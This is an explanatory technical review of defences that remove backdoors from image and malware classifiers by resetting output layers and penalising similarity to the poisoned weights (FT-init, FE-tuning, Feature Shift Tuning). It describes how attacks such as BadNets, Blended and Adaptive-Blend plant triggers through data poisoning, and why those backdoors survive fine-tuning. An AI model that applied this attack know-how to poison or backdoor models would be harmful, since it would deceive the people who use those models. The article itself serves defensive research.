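# Removing Neural Network Backdoors by Resetting Layers and Pushing Weights Away from the Poisoned Model

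## Backdoors and why clean fine-tuning often leaves them in place

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network so that it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. In image classification, the trigger usually makes the network output a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target label, whatever the picture shows. Attackers mostly plant backdoors by altering some of the training examples, and the share they alter is called the poisoning rate.

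Replacing a network suspected of carrying a backdoor with a newly trained one is expensive, and the original training data may be unavailable, so much research focuses on repairing the network instead. The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on clean examples, but this often leaves the backdoor working. Other defenses try to solve this problem by resetting some of the network's weights or pushing them away from their poisoned values.

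Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor that later work often uses as an example. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign photographs, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to a training set of American traffic signs. The trained detector mistook 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square for speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labeled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

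In language, the trigger is typically a word or phrase. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes text generators that produce offensive completions when a chosen phrase appears in the prompt. It also explains why models learn such triggers. If a training image shows a stop sign with a sticker on it but is labeled as a speed limit sign, the sticker is the only feature that predicts the label, and it is easy to learn.

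### What the attacker and the defender have

Researchers differ in how much control they assume the attacker has. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) consider an attacker who controls the whole training run and may even set weights by hand. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) mainly consider a weaker attacker who can only add altered examples to the training data.

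The defender's position varies less. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) describes a defender who holds the weights and can retrain them. This defender also has a small set of trusted examples, the clean tuning set, but does not know the trigger or the target label and has no poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, experimenters usually give the defender 2% or 5% of the training set, which is 1,000 or 2,500 images. Wei and colleagues suggest buying a clean set, collecting it online, generating it or filtering it out of dirtier data. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a defender may sometimes have no clean set at all.

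Six attacks recur in the experiments. The specific settings below are those of Min and colleagues.

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image, here a checkerboard in the lower right corner.
- Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image (a Hello Kitty pattern at a blend ratio of 0.2).
- WaNet warps the image slightly, so there is no patch to find.
- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, adds an invisible trigger that differs from image to image.
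- SIG lays a sinusoidal signal over images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
- The label-consistent attack also keeps labels correct. It first distorts target-class images so that their real content is harder to learn, then adds the trigger.

Because the last two attacks poison only images that already belong to the target class, their poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%.

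Two numbers describe how a defense did. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and the defender wants it low. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, folded the two into a Defense Effectiveness Rating:

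DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1) / 2

In a result from Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning a network with a Blended backdoor lowered its ASR from 99.92% to 96.11% and its clean accuracy from 93.47% to 92.78%. These are drops of 0.0381 and 0.0069, so the rating is (0.0381 − 0.0069 + 1) / 2, or about 0.516. This is a poor score, since a defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. For a BadNets backdoor, the same procedure cut ASR from 95.03% to 1.48% and scored 0.961. The rating also depends on the ASR before the defense. If only half of triggered inputs worked at that point, even perfect removal cannot score above 0.75, so it is safer to read the rating alongside the ASR itself.

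### Plain fine-tuning at high and low poisoning rates

The network can be divided into a feature extractor and an output layer. The feature extractor, φ(θ; x), consists of every layer before the last and uses weights θ to turn an input x into a list of numbers called features. The output layer uses weights w to turn those features into one score per class, wᵀφ(θ; x). A defender can fine-tune both θ and w, or freeze θ and train only w, which is called linear probing.

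Early evidence on full fine-tuning was mixed, though the summaries were sometimes rosier. Goldblum and colleagues wrote in their survey that tuning an entire pre-trained model on a new task virtually eliminated the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had found something patchier when they tuned on the original task. Clean tuning took the ASR of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to zero, but a speech backdoor fell only from 77% to 43.5% and a traffic-sign backdoor from 99.1% to 92.1%. (The traffic-sign attack counted any misclassification as a success, which makes the defender's job harder.)

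Min and colleagues asked whether the poisoning rate determines if clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent) at poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, omitting 20% for the label-consistent attack. They then fine-tuned either the whole network or only the output layer, each at three learning rates, and focused on results where clean accuracy stayed around 92%.

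Both methods worked at 10% and above. Training only the output layer worked better, lowering ASR to below 5% on every attack while reducing clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both methods mostly failed, although the label-consistent backdoor was still removed at 5%. The table gives their ASR figures for the two lowest rates.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Untreated | Output layer only | Full fine-tuning |
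|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 |
| Average | | 89.94 | 90.91 | 74.36 |

Output-layer tuning left the average attack success rate at 90.91%, slightly higher than with no defense. Full fine-tuning left it at 74.36%, but this makes the method look more effective than it was, because the average includes SSBA, which Min and colleagues note was already a weak attack at these poisoning rates. Without the two SSBA rows, full fine-tuning lowered the average from about 98% to 92% and reduced clean accuracy by roughly two points.

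This result is awkward for defenders, who might expect a backdoor learned from 250 poisoned images to be easier to remove than one learned from 5,000. A low poisoning rate also suits the attacker, who has fewer examples to insert. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes.

The 10% threshold does not hold for every attack, however. Zhu and colleagues also worked on CIFAR-10, with a close relative of ResNet-18 and a tuning set of 2,500 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, full fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.70% but left Blended at 82.22% and SSBA at 90.04%. Wei and colleagues also found that, at this rate, fine-tuning sharply reduced the ASR of BadNets but barely changed that of Blended. When Zhu and colleagues increased the tuning set from 1% to 10% of the training data, the ASR of Blended after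 tuning fell only from 87.98% to 77.20%. The learning rate may account for some of the disagreement between Min and colleagues, who went as high as 0.03, and Zhu and colleagues, who used 0.01, but neither group isolated the cause. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on both the poisoning rate and the attack, neither of which a defender knows.

Later summaries tend to omit this detail. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) cites Min and colleagues when it reports that tuning any combination of feature extractor and output layer was largely ineffective. The results it refers to are in the table above and cover only the two lowest rates.

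### Why clean data exerts so little pressure

If two networks give identical outputs on every clean image but only one has a backdoor, their loss on clean data is the same. Fine-tuning to minimize this loss therefore does not directly push the backdoored network toward the other one. If fine-tuning does remove the backdoor, it does so as a side effect of weight changes that lower the clean loss.

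Wei and colleagues put this as a gap between two objectives. Write ℓ for the loss on one example, f for the network, y for the correct label, Δ for the trigger and ŷ for the target label. The defender would like to minimize

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] − E[ℓ(f(x + Δ), ŷ)]

where E is the average over clean examples. The first term is the clean loss. The second is the backdoor loss, which is low while the backdoor works, so the minus sign rewards breaking it. But computing the second term takes Δ and ŷ, and the defender has neither. Fine-tuning minimizes the first term and ignores the second.

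Liu and colleagues had earlier described the problem in single neurons. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. Some neurons stayed at zero on clean images and became active only when the trigger appeared. Small changes to such a neuron's weights don't affect the network's output on clean images, so the gradient of the clean loss with respect to those weights is zero, and gradient descent leaves them as the attacker set them.

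Dormant neurons cannot fully explain why backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that forces clean and triggered inputs through the same neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data should weaken the backdoor. With traffic signs, the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%, a far bigger drop than for the ordinary attack. With speech, it fell from 78% to 52%, which is slightly worse for the defender than the result for the ordinary attack.

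Zhu and colleagues offer a second reason. A poisoned network already fits clean data well, so the clean loss is low and its gradients are small. They measured gradients for the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer and found that all were tiny, with no significant difference between neurons that respond strongly to the trigger and the others. The weights barely changed during fine-tuning. On this view, the updates are too small to move the network away from its starting solution. Wei and colleagues found support for this when they measured the clean and backdoor losses along the path from the poisoned weights to the tuned ones.

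Neither reason explains why a lower poisoning rate should make a backdoor harder to remove. Min and colleagues argue that the rate affects where the feature extractor places triggered inputs. At a high rate, it places them in a region of their own, away from clean images of the target class, so the output layer can stop assigning that region to the target label without hurting accuracy on clean images. At a low rate, triggered inputs land among the clean target-class images. An output layer that classifies those clean images correctly will then assign the triggered ones to the same class, and retraining w alone cannot separate them. The features have to shift, and full fine-tuning on clean data shifts them too little.

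The account explains well why tuning the output layer sometimes fails, but it explains less fully why it sometimes succeeds. When clean and triggered inputs occupy separate regions of feature space, the output layer can drop the backdoor, but clean data contain no triggered inputs, so fine-tuning on them does not require it to. Perhaps the large learning rates that Min and colleagues used for the output layer, 0.3 to 0.7, moved its weights w far enough to break the link between the trigger and the target label by accident.

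This finding is also in some tension with the work on shared neurons, where overlap between clean and backdoor activity sometimes helped fine-tuning, but both can be true. Clean and backdoored inputs may activate the same neurons and still have different features, because features also depend on how strongly each neuron fires. Overlapping neurons let the gradient reach the backdoor, whereas the clean loss favors keeping the existing mapping when features overlap.

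The direct evidence for entanglement is thin. It consists of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. For Blended, the triggered images stand apart from the target class at 10% poisoning and mix with it at 1%. These plots depend on the algorithm's settings, and overlap in them does not prove that a linear layer could not separate the groups in the original feature space. The comparison of the two rates also covers only Blended. A plot by Zhu and colleagues even suggests the opposite. After full fine-tuning of a Blended model poisoned at 10%, the triggered images still clustered together, and 82.22% of them were still classified as the target label.

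The plots are only suggestive. A better test is to force the features to move and see whether the backdoor weakens. Min and colleagues did this by resetting the output layer before fine-tuning.

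## Resetting the output layer before retraining

Min and colleagues tested two procedures. In both, the defender first replaces the trained output-layer weights w with random ones and keeps the poisoned model's feature extractor weights θ. The procedures differ in what the defender trains next.

- In FT-init, the defender trains w and θ together on the clean tuning set.
- In FE-tuning, the defender freezes the random w and trains only θ.

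Resetting the output layer immediately deals with the problem of tiny gradients. With random output weights, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of roughly one tenth, so its loss is near ln 10, or about 2.3, and its gradients are large.

Where those gradients go depends on what is frozen. For one image with correct label y, let p_c be the probability that the network gives class c, and w_c the output weights for that class. The gradients of the usual classification loss are

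∂ℓ/∂w_c = (p_c − 1[c = y]) φ

∂ℓ/∂φ = Σ_c (p_c − 1[c = y]) w_c

where 1[c = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Following the first gradient downhill moves each w_c toward the features of its own class. Following the second moves an image's features toward the output weights of its class, and backpropagation turns this into changes in θ.

FT-init uses both gradients, so it updates both w and the features. Because the poisoned extractor already separates the clean classes well, w can fit them quickly. As p_y approaches 1, both gradients shrink and the features stop moving. In FE-tuning, w stays fixed at its random initial values, so the loss falls only if the features move to align with it.

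The output layer has to be reset as well as frozen. Min and colleagues first tried training the feature extractor beneath the original output layer and found that the features did not change enough. They suggest that the output layer's original weights restricted the change.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the extractor outputs two features and there are two classes, the target class and one other. Clean target images have features (2, 0), and clean images of the other class have features (0, 2). When an image of the other class carries the trigger, the poisoned extractor gives it features (2, 0.5), close to those of clean target images.

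With two classes, only the difference d between the two sets of output weights matters, and the network outputs the target label when d·φ is positive. If the poisoned model has d = (1, −1), a triggered image with φ = (2, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the backdoor works.

Suppose resetting the output layer gives d = (−1, 1), the exact opposite of its old direction. The triggered image then scores −1.5 and the backdoor is gone, but the network also misclassifies every clean image. The defender now holds the features fixed and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the summed loss of two clean images, one from each class. Each entry of d changes by about 1.76, which gives d ≈ (0.76, −0.76). The triggered image now scores about 1.14, so the network again assigns it the target label. Training on clean data alone has returned d to its old direction, and further training only makes d longer.

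If the defender freezes d at (−1, 1) instead, the clean features have to move. But the clean loss doesn't determine where triggered images end up, so only an experiment can show whether freezing d removes the backdoor. The extractor might swap its two outputs. Clean target images would then have features (0, 2), and the triggered image would have (0.5, 2) and score 1.5 as before. Or the extractor might relearn the classes in a way that weakens the trigger's effect, and the triggered image would be classified correctly.

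But a reset can remove the backdoor if the trigger has its own feature. Suppose a third feature is zero for every clean image, and triggered images of the other class have features (0, 2, 3). With d = (1, −1, 1), the poisoned network gives them a score of 1, so the backdoor works. Retraining the old output layer on clean images never changes the third weight, because its gradient is multiplied by a feature that is always zero. A reset replaces that weight with a random value, which clean training also leaves unchanged. If the new value is 0.1 and the other two weights return to 1 and −1, the score is −1.7, so the backdoor no longer works even though the features stay the same.

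### Origins in federated learning

Min and colleagues got the idea of resetting the output layer from *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), whose results resemble the three-feature case. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending weight updates to a server, without pooling their data. In the personalized version, each client also keeps its own model. Qin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and had one client poison half of its images.

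FedRep, a personalized method in which clients share a feature extractor but each train a private output layer, resisted the attacks well. The ASR stayed below 20% for Blended and below 10% for the other attacks. When the researchers plotted the shared features, most triggered images formed a single cluster, so the extractor had learned the trigger. But the honest clients had trained their output layers only on clean data, so those layers had not learned to connect that cluster with the target label.

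Qin and colleagues turned this into a defense called Simple-Tuning. Each client resets the output layer of the finished model and retrains only that layer for 10 epochs, or passes through its data. The extractor stays frozen, which is the reverse of FE-tuning. On a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary federated averaging, Simple-Tuning cut the ASR of BadNets from 89.2% to 39.3% and that of Blended from 97.5% to 47.2%. On a small convolutional network, the ASR fell from 76.5% to 6.4% for BadNets and from 76.7% to 13.8% for Blended. Retraining the output layer without resetting it barely changed the ASR, as expected from the three-feature example.

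The 39% to 47% left on ResNet-18 suggests that part of the backdoor lay in features shared with the target class. It is odd, though, that the triggered images formed a separate cluster, because only 0.55% of all training images were poisoned, and Min and colleagues expect triggered and clean features to mix at such rates. Perhaps the cluster formed because half of the attacking client's training data was poisoned. The plot also came from FedRep, not from the models that Simple-Tuning repaired.

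(The reset itself is older. Qin and colleagues note that Adi and colleagues had tried a randomized output layer in 2018 against watermarks, which are triggers that owners plant to identify their models.)

### Results on CIFAR-10

Min and colleagues ran FT-init and FE-tuning on the low-poisoning models whose backdoors plain fine-tuning had failed to remove. The defender had 2% of the training data and retrained for 100 epochs. The results are averages over the same four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

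| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.94 | 94.68 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.36 | 92.61 |
| FT-init | 52.60 | 93.64 |
| FE-tuning | 15.11 | 91.81 |

Resetting the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network (FT-init) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 22 points more than plain fine-tuning did. Freezing the new output layer as well (FE-tuning) lowered ASR by another 37 points, but accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with FT-init. The paper's text reports larger average drops in ASR, 35.61 points for FT-init and 77.70 for FE-tuning. Its table gives a drop of 21.76 points for FT-init relative to full fine-tuning and 75.80 for FE-tuning relative to output-layer tuning.

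FT-init's average combines very different results. It reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 16.72% at a poisoning rate of 1% but only to 79.32% at 0.5%, and it left the label-consistent attack at about 90% and 96%. FE-tuning was more consistent and brought three of the four attacks below 9% at both poisoning rates. The label-consistent attack still succeeded 64.97% of the time at the 1% rate and 22.22% at the 0.5% rate. The extractor may have moved these triggered images along with the target class, as in the swap above, but nobody has checked this.

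Min and colleagues also plotted the features for the Blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate. After FE-tuning, the features of triggered images were separate from those of the target class, but after FT-init the two were still mixed. This fits the explanation that FT-init moves the features too little, though such plots can be misleading.

### Other datasets and networks

Min and colleagues then tested more attacks and datasets. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models were again ResNet-18 networks. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they used a Swin transformer already trained on the much larger ImageNet, and gave the defender 5% of the training data. Each cell below gives average ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

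| Dataset | No defense | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.81 / 94.06 | 43.90 / 93.43 | 11.75 / 91.50 |
| GTSRB | 82.13 / 97.40 | 67.04 / 97.29 | 43.87 / 95.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.41 / 85.22 | 1.90 / 80.38 | 0.01 / 71.51 |

The average ASR of 67.04% on GTSRB makes FT-init look more effective than it was against most attacks, because the method nearly eliminated WaNet. Without the three WaNet rows, the average fell only from about 87% to 82%. FT-init sometimes strengthened the backdoor, as with SIG at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where it raised the ASR from 63.87% in the untreated model to 93.14%. On GTSRB, the ASR also rose during retraining with both FT-init and FE-tuning. FE-tuning keeps the output layer fixed while it retrains the extractor, so the extractor must have moved triggered images back toward the target class.

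The pattern reverses on Tiny-ImageNet. FT-init removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, and most of its remaining average ASR came from BadNets at 5% poisoning, where ASR was 15.21%. FE-tuning reduced ASR slightly more but lost almost 14 points of accuracy, while FT-init lost fewer than five, so FT-init was the better choice. Min and colleagues blame FE-tuning's accuracy losses on the random output layer. With 200 classes, the extractor has to rearrange good pretrained features around 200 arbitrary directions, using only a small tuning set.

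Pretraining may explain why FT-init worked so much better on the transformer, though this is conjecture. The Swin network had learned its features before it was trained on any poisoned images, and the attacker's training lasted only 10 epochs. The backdoor may therefore have changed the feature extractor very little and depended mostly on the output layer, which the reset erases.

Learning rates are another possible explanation. The defender retrained the poisoned Swin models at a rate of 0.005, five times the original training rate of 0.001. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, most poisoned models were trained at an initial rate of 0.1, and the defender retrained them at 0.01. WaNet fits this pattern, because Min and colleagues had to lower its initial training rate to 0.01, the same as the defender's, and both resets reduced its attack success rate to about 3% or less. But WaNet may be easy to remove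 anyway, since other defenses removed it too. Plain fine-tuning of the Swin models at 0.005 would help separate the effect of the reset from that of the learning rate, but the Tiny-ImageNet comparison doesn't include it.

Both resets did worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though GTSRB has more classes, so the number of classes does not explain the results by itself. Accuracy on GTSRB recovered almost completely under FT-init, so the old features may have needed little change to fit the clean traffic signs again.

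### Malware classifiers

The weakest results come from outside image recognition. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) used FT-init and FE-tuning as baselines for its own method of repairing malware classifiers. The classifiers had three hidden layers and labeled programs benign or malicious. The attacker wanted malware carrying the trigger to pass as benign, and the defender had clean data equal in size to 10% of the training set.

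On EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, both resets left the attack success rate above 99% at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%.

This attack is a real counterpart to the two-feature example. The attacker looks for feature values that already push a classifier toward "benign" and adds them to malware. Even a network trained without poisoned data labeled 70.19% of the triggered malware benign according to one of the paper's tables, and up to 90% according to its text. A classifier can therefore learn much of the trigger's effect from clean programs. Restoring a cleanly trained network would still leave a high ASR, so the resets should not be expected to bring it near zero, but they did not reduce it even to 70%.

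AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, is a cleaner test because the attacker protected a single malware family and an unpoisoned network had an ASR of only 0.01%. The resets gave erratic results, shown here as ASR in percent.

| Poisoning rate | No defense | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.91 | 82.36 | 70.38 |
| 1% | 99.90 | 98.62 | 97.07 |
| 2% | 99.45 | 56.23 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 99.72 | 99.90 | 56.09 |

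The size of the tuning set had an equally unpredictable effect. At 5% poisoning, FT-init left ASR at 99.83% when the defender had 1% of the training data, removed the backdoor completely with 2% or 5%, and failed again with 10%. FE-tuning showed a similar pattern. With the smallest tuning set, FE-tuning also cut accuracy to 77.66%. About 90% of the apps in the collection are benign, so labeling every app benign would have been more accurate.

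Having only two classes may weaken FE-tuning. A frozen random output layer then fixes only one direction in feature space, and the extractor might align its features with that direction through a small adjustment that leaves the backdoor intact. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the results vary so much between settings.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings partly to the random values drawn in the reset and partly to which apps are in the tuning set. Malware families share code and libraries, and some benign apps have features that overlap with the trigger. Training on those apps can preserve the weights the backdoor uses. They found that larger tuning sets did not solve this for methods such as FE-tuning, which still tended to return to the poisoned state.

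## Feature Shift Tuning: penalizing similarity to the original output layer

In FT-init, the new output layer can become similar to the old one again during training. FE-tuning prevents this by freezing the output layer at random values, but that lowers accuracy. Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to avoid both problems. Like FT-init, it resets the output layer and trains the whole network, but it adds a penalty that grows as the new output weights become more similar to the original ones.

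### The objective and the algorithm

Write w_ori for the output-layer weights of the poisoned model and w for the new ones. FST chooses θ and w to minimize

E[ℓ(wᵀφ(θ; x), y)] + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

The first term is the clean loss, here cross-entropy averaged over the tuning set. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is the sum of each new weight times the original weight in the same position. It is positive when the two weight vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The defender chooses α, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The constraint keeps w the same length as w_ori, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

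The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Replace the output weights with random values and keep the poisoned model's θ.
2. Draw a batch of images from the clean tuning set.
3. Compute the gradient of the clean loss for θ, and the gradient of the clean loss plus the penalty for w.
4. Take one gradient step on both.
5. Multiply w by ‖w_ori‖ / ‖w‖, which restores its original length.
6. Repeat from step 2.

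The penalty's gradient with respect to w is αw_ori at every step, so the penalty only subtracts a small multiple of the original output weights from the new ones. Its gradient with respect to θ is zero, so it doesn't change the feature extractor directly. The features change because training has to keep the clean loss low while the penalty pushes the output layer away from its original weights.

A small example shows one step for an output layer with only two weights. Let w_ori = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their inner product is 24. With α = 0.2, the penalty's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the classification gradient and taking a step of size 0.5 gives

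(4, 3) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.7, 2.6)

This vector has length 4.52, so the algorithm rescales it to length 5, which gives about (4.09, 2.87). The inner product has fallen from 24 to about 23.8, and the angle between w and w_ori has grown from 16 to 18 degrees. Further steps would keep turning w until it pointed exactly away from w_ori, at (−3, −4), but in real training the classification gradient counteracts this turning.

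A real output layer also starts much further from the original than in this example. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so for ten classes w has 5,120 entries, and a random vector with that many entries is almost at right angles to any fixed one. The reset alone therefore brings the inner product close to zero. The penalty then opposes any return toward w_ori and can push the inner product below zero.

### Why the method needs a fixed length and uses output weights

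Without the constraint on the length of w, the objective would have no minimum. Once w points away from w_ori, doubling its length makes the inner product twice as negative, which lowers the total loss, and the extractor can keep the clean loss low by adapting its features. Min and colleagues added the constraint to stop w from growing until the inner product dominated the loss. They fixed the length of w to that of w_ori so that the defender would not have to tune another setting. When they compared FST with and without the constraint, they found that the constraint made training steadier and helped accuracy recover in fewer epochs.

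Feature Shift Tuning aims to move the features, but its penalty applies to the output weights. The most direct method would push the features of triggered images away from those of clean images, but the defender has no triggered images. Min and colleagues argue that the original output weights, w_ori, can stand in for the features they were trained on. Training builds output weights largely by adding and subtracting image features. Triggered images carried the target label during the attacker's training, so their features were added to that label's weights.

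Similarity to the original weights is, however, a crude proxy for the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images contributed to the target label's weights alongside about 5,000 clean ones. The penalty does not separate the two contributions, so it also pushes the weights away from directions that the network uses to classify clean images. It applies to the weights of the other nine classes too.

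### Results in the original experiments

Min and colleagues tested FST on the same poisoned models as FT-init and FE-tuning, again giving the defender 2% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 5% on Tiny-ImageNet. They trained for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for the two resets, and for 15 epochs on the other datasets. With 1,000 images in batches of 128, ten epochs take only about 80 gradient steps. The table gives averages over all attacks and poisoning rates, in percent.

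| Dataset | α | ASR before | ASR after FST | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 87.81 | 0.52 | 94.06 | 93.07 |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 82.13 | 0.41 | 97.40 | 96.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.001 | 95.41 | 0.19 | 85.22 | 79.67 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ASR was low in all 35 settings. The highest was 3.24%, for Blended at 1% poisoning on GTSRB. The ASR of the label-consistent backdoor at 0.5% poisoning, which was still 96.16% after FT-init, fell to 1.71%. On GTSRB, where the backdoor had gradually returned during training with both resets, the ASR stayed low throughout. Accuracy losses were less consistent. For BadNets at 5% poisoning on GTSRB, accuracy fell from 98.85% to 94.05%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it fell by more than five points, which is more than the "slight compromise" that Min and colleagues concede for large models.

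FST did better than the established defenses in the same comparison. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that react strongly to adversarial noise, left an average ASR of 7.90% on CIFAR-10. About two-thirds of this came from one failure, the label-consistent attack at 0.5%, and ANP would have averaged about 2.9% without it. Natural Gradient Fine-tuning left 15.00%. I-BAU, which simulates possible triggers and trains the network to resist them, left about 21% when one averages its individual results. (The average printed in the paper is much higher and doesn't match them.)

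The penalty probably contributed little to the Tiny-ImageNet result. With α and the learning rate both at 0.001, each step subtracts only a millionth of w_ori. Momentum multiplies the effect of each gradient by about ten, but the penalty's total contribution over the run is still only about 2% of the length of w_ori, compared with roughly 150% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, FST was therefore close to FT-init with a fixed output-weight length, and FT-init had already cut the average ASR to 1.90%. On CIFAR-100, also with a Swin transformer and the same α, the two methods finished at 0.34% and 0.38%.

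The reset doesn't need an unusually high learning rate to work on Swin models, since FST removed their backdoors at the attacker's own rate of 0.001. FT-init also worked well on these models, but it used five times the attacker's rate, so its results alone left open the possibility that the high rate explained its success.

### Changing the settings and the attack

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues varied the penalty weight α for BadNets and Blended attacks at poisoning rates of 5% and 1%. As α rose from 0 to 0.1, the ASR dropped quickly to below 5%. Raising α further kept the ASR below 4% and reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. A defender who cannot measure the ASR needs this tolerance, because they can tell only from clean accuracy whether α is too large and cannot tell directly whether it is too small.

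The size of the tuning set mattered little. With only 0.1% of the training data (50 images, or about five per class), FST still brought the overall ASR below 2%. Min and colleagues credit the length constraint, which gives the algorithm fewer possible solutions to search. It probably also helps that the extractor already separates the clean classes when tuning starts, so FST does not have to relearn them from 50 images.

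FST also worked against attacks designed to make clean and triggered features hard to separate. Adaptive-Blend poisons only 150 CIFAR-10 images and adds another 150 that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which discourages the network from placing triggered images in a separate region of feature space. FST lowered the attack's ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on GTSRB. It was somewhat less effective against a related attack with a patch trigger and 450 correctly labeled images, where it left an ASR of 5.42% and reduced accuracy by about three points.

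Min and colleagues describe Adaptive-Blend as a powerful adaptive attack against FST, but its designers built it to evade defenses that look for separate clusters of triggered images, which FST doesn't do. An attacker who knew about FST could choose weights that keep the backdoor working after the output layer changes, at least if they controlled the whole training run. A stronger test came from an attack in which the attacker does control training and trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar features. FST cut its attack success rate to below 1% in all six settings, although this attack wasn't designed to counter the output-layer penalty either.

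### The failure on VGG19

VGG19, an older image network, exposed a weakness in the method. Its classifier contains several linear layers, whereas that of ResNet-18 has one. When Min and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer only, it failed to remove the backdoors. They then applied it to every linear layer in the classifier, replacing the penalty with

α Σᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wᵢ,ori⟩

where i runs over those layers. This worked much better without hurting accuracy.

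One likely reason is that the earlier linear layers can compensate for a change in the last one. If the penalty reverses the roles of two inputs to the last layer, the layer before it can swap the corresponding outputs, and the network then computes much the same function as before. The convolutional layers, which turn the image into features, hardly have to change. ResNet-18 has no earlier linear layers, so any such adjustment has to happen in its convolutional layers. This explanation is an inference from the structure of the two networks. Min and colleagues only suggest that the additional layers are the cause.

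The repaired version reduced the average ASR on VGG19 from 90.13% to 6.18% and lowered accuracy by about 4.4 points. Its results were less consistent than on ResNet-18. SIG at 1% still succeeded 18.28% of the time, and Adaptive-Blend's ASR fell from 66.84% to 45.44%. A simplified version of Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced Adaptive-Blend's ASR to 14.57%. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, the original FST worked without any extension, reducing the average ASR to 2.68% and 2.72%, respectively.

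The penalty has to cover enough of the network that the remaining layers cannot easily undo its effect. How much is enough depends on the architecture. In VGG19, for example, penalizing the output layer alone may not be enough.

### Later tests by other researchers

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues got much worse results with FST in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). They ran it as a comparison for their own defense, with code based on the original implementation and the same values of α. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows the ASR after FST, in percent. It includes three attacks not discussed above. Trojan stamps a small picture on the image, Lira learns a nearly invisible trigger, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger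 for each image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 100.00 | 84.20 |
| Trojan | 80.29 | 95.40 | 15.66 |
| Blended | 36.19 | 17.73 | 15.83 |
| Lira | 19.88 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| WaNet | 2.23 | 0.01 | 1.58 |
| Input-aware | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.47 |
| Average | 39.93 | 35.53 | 21.46 |

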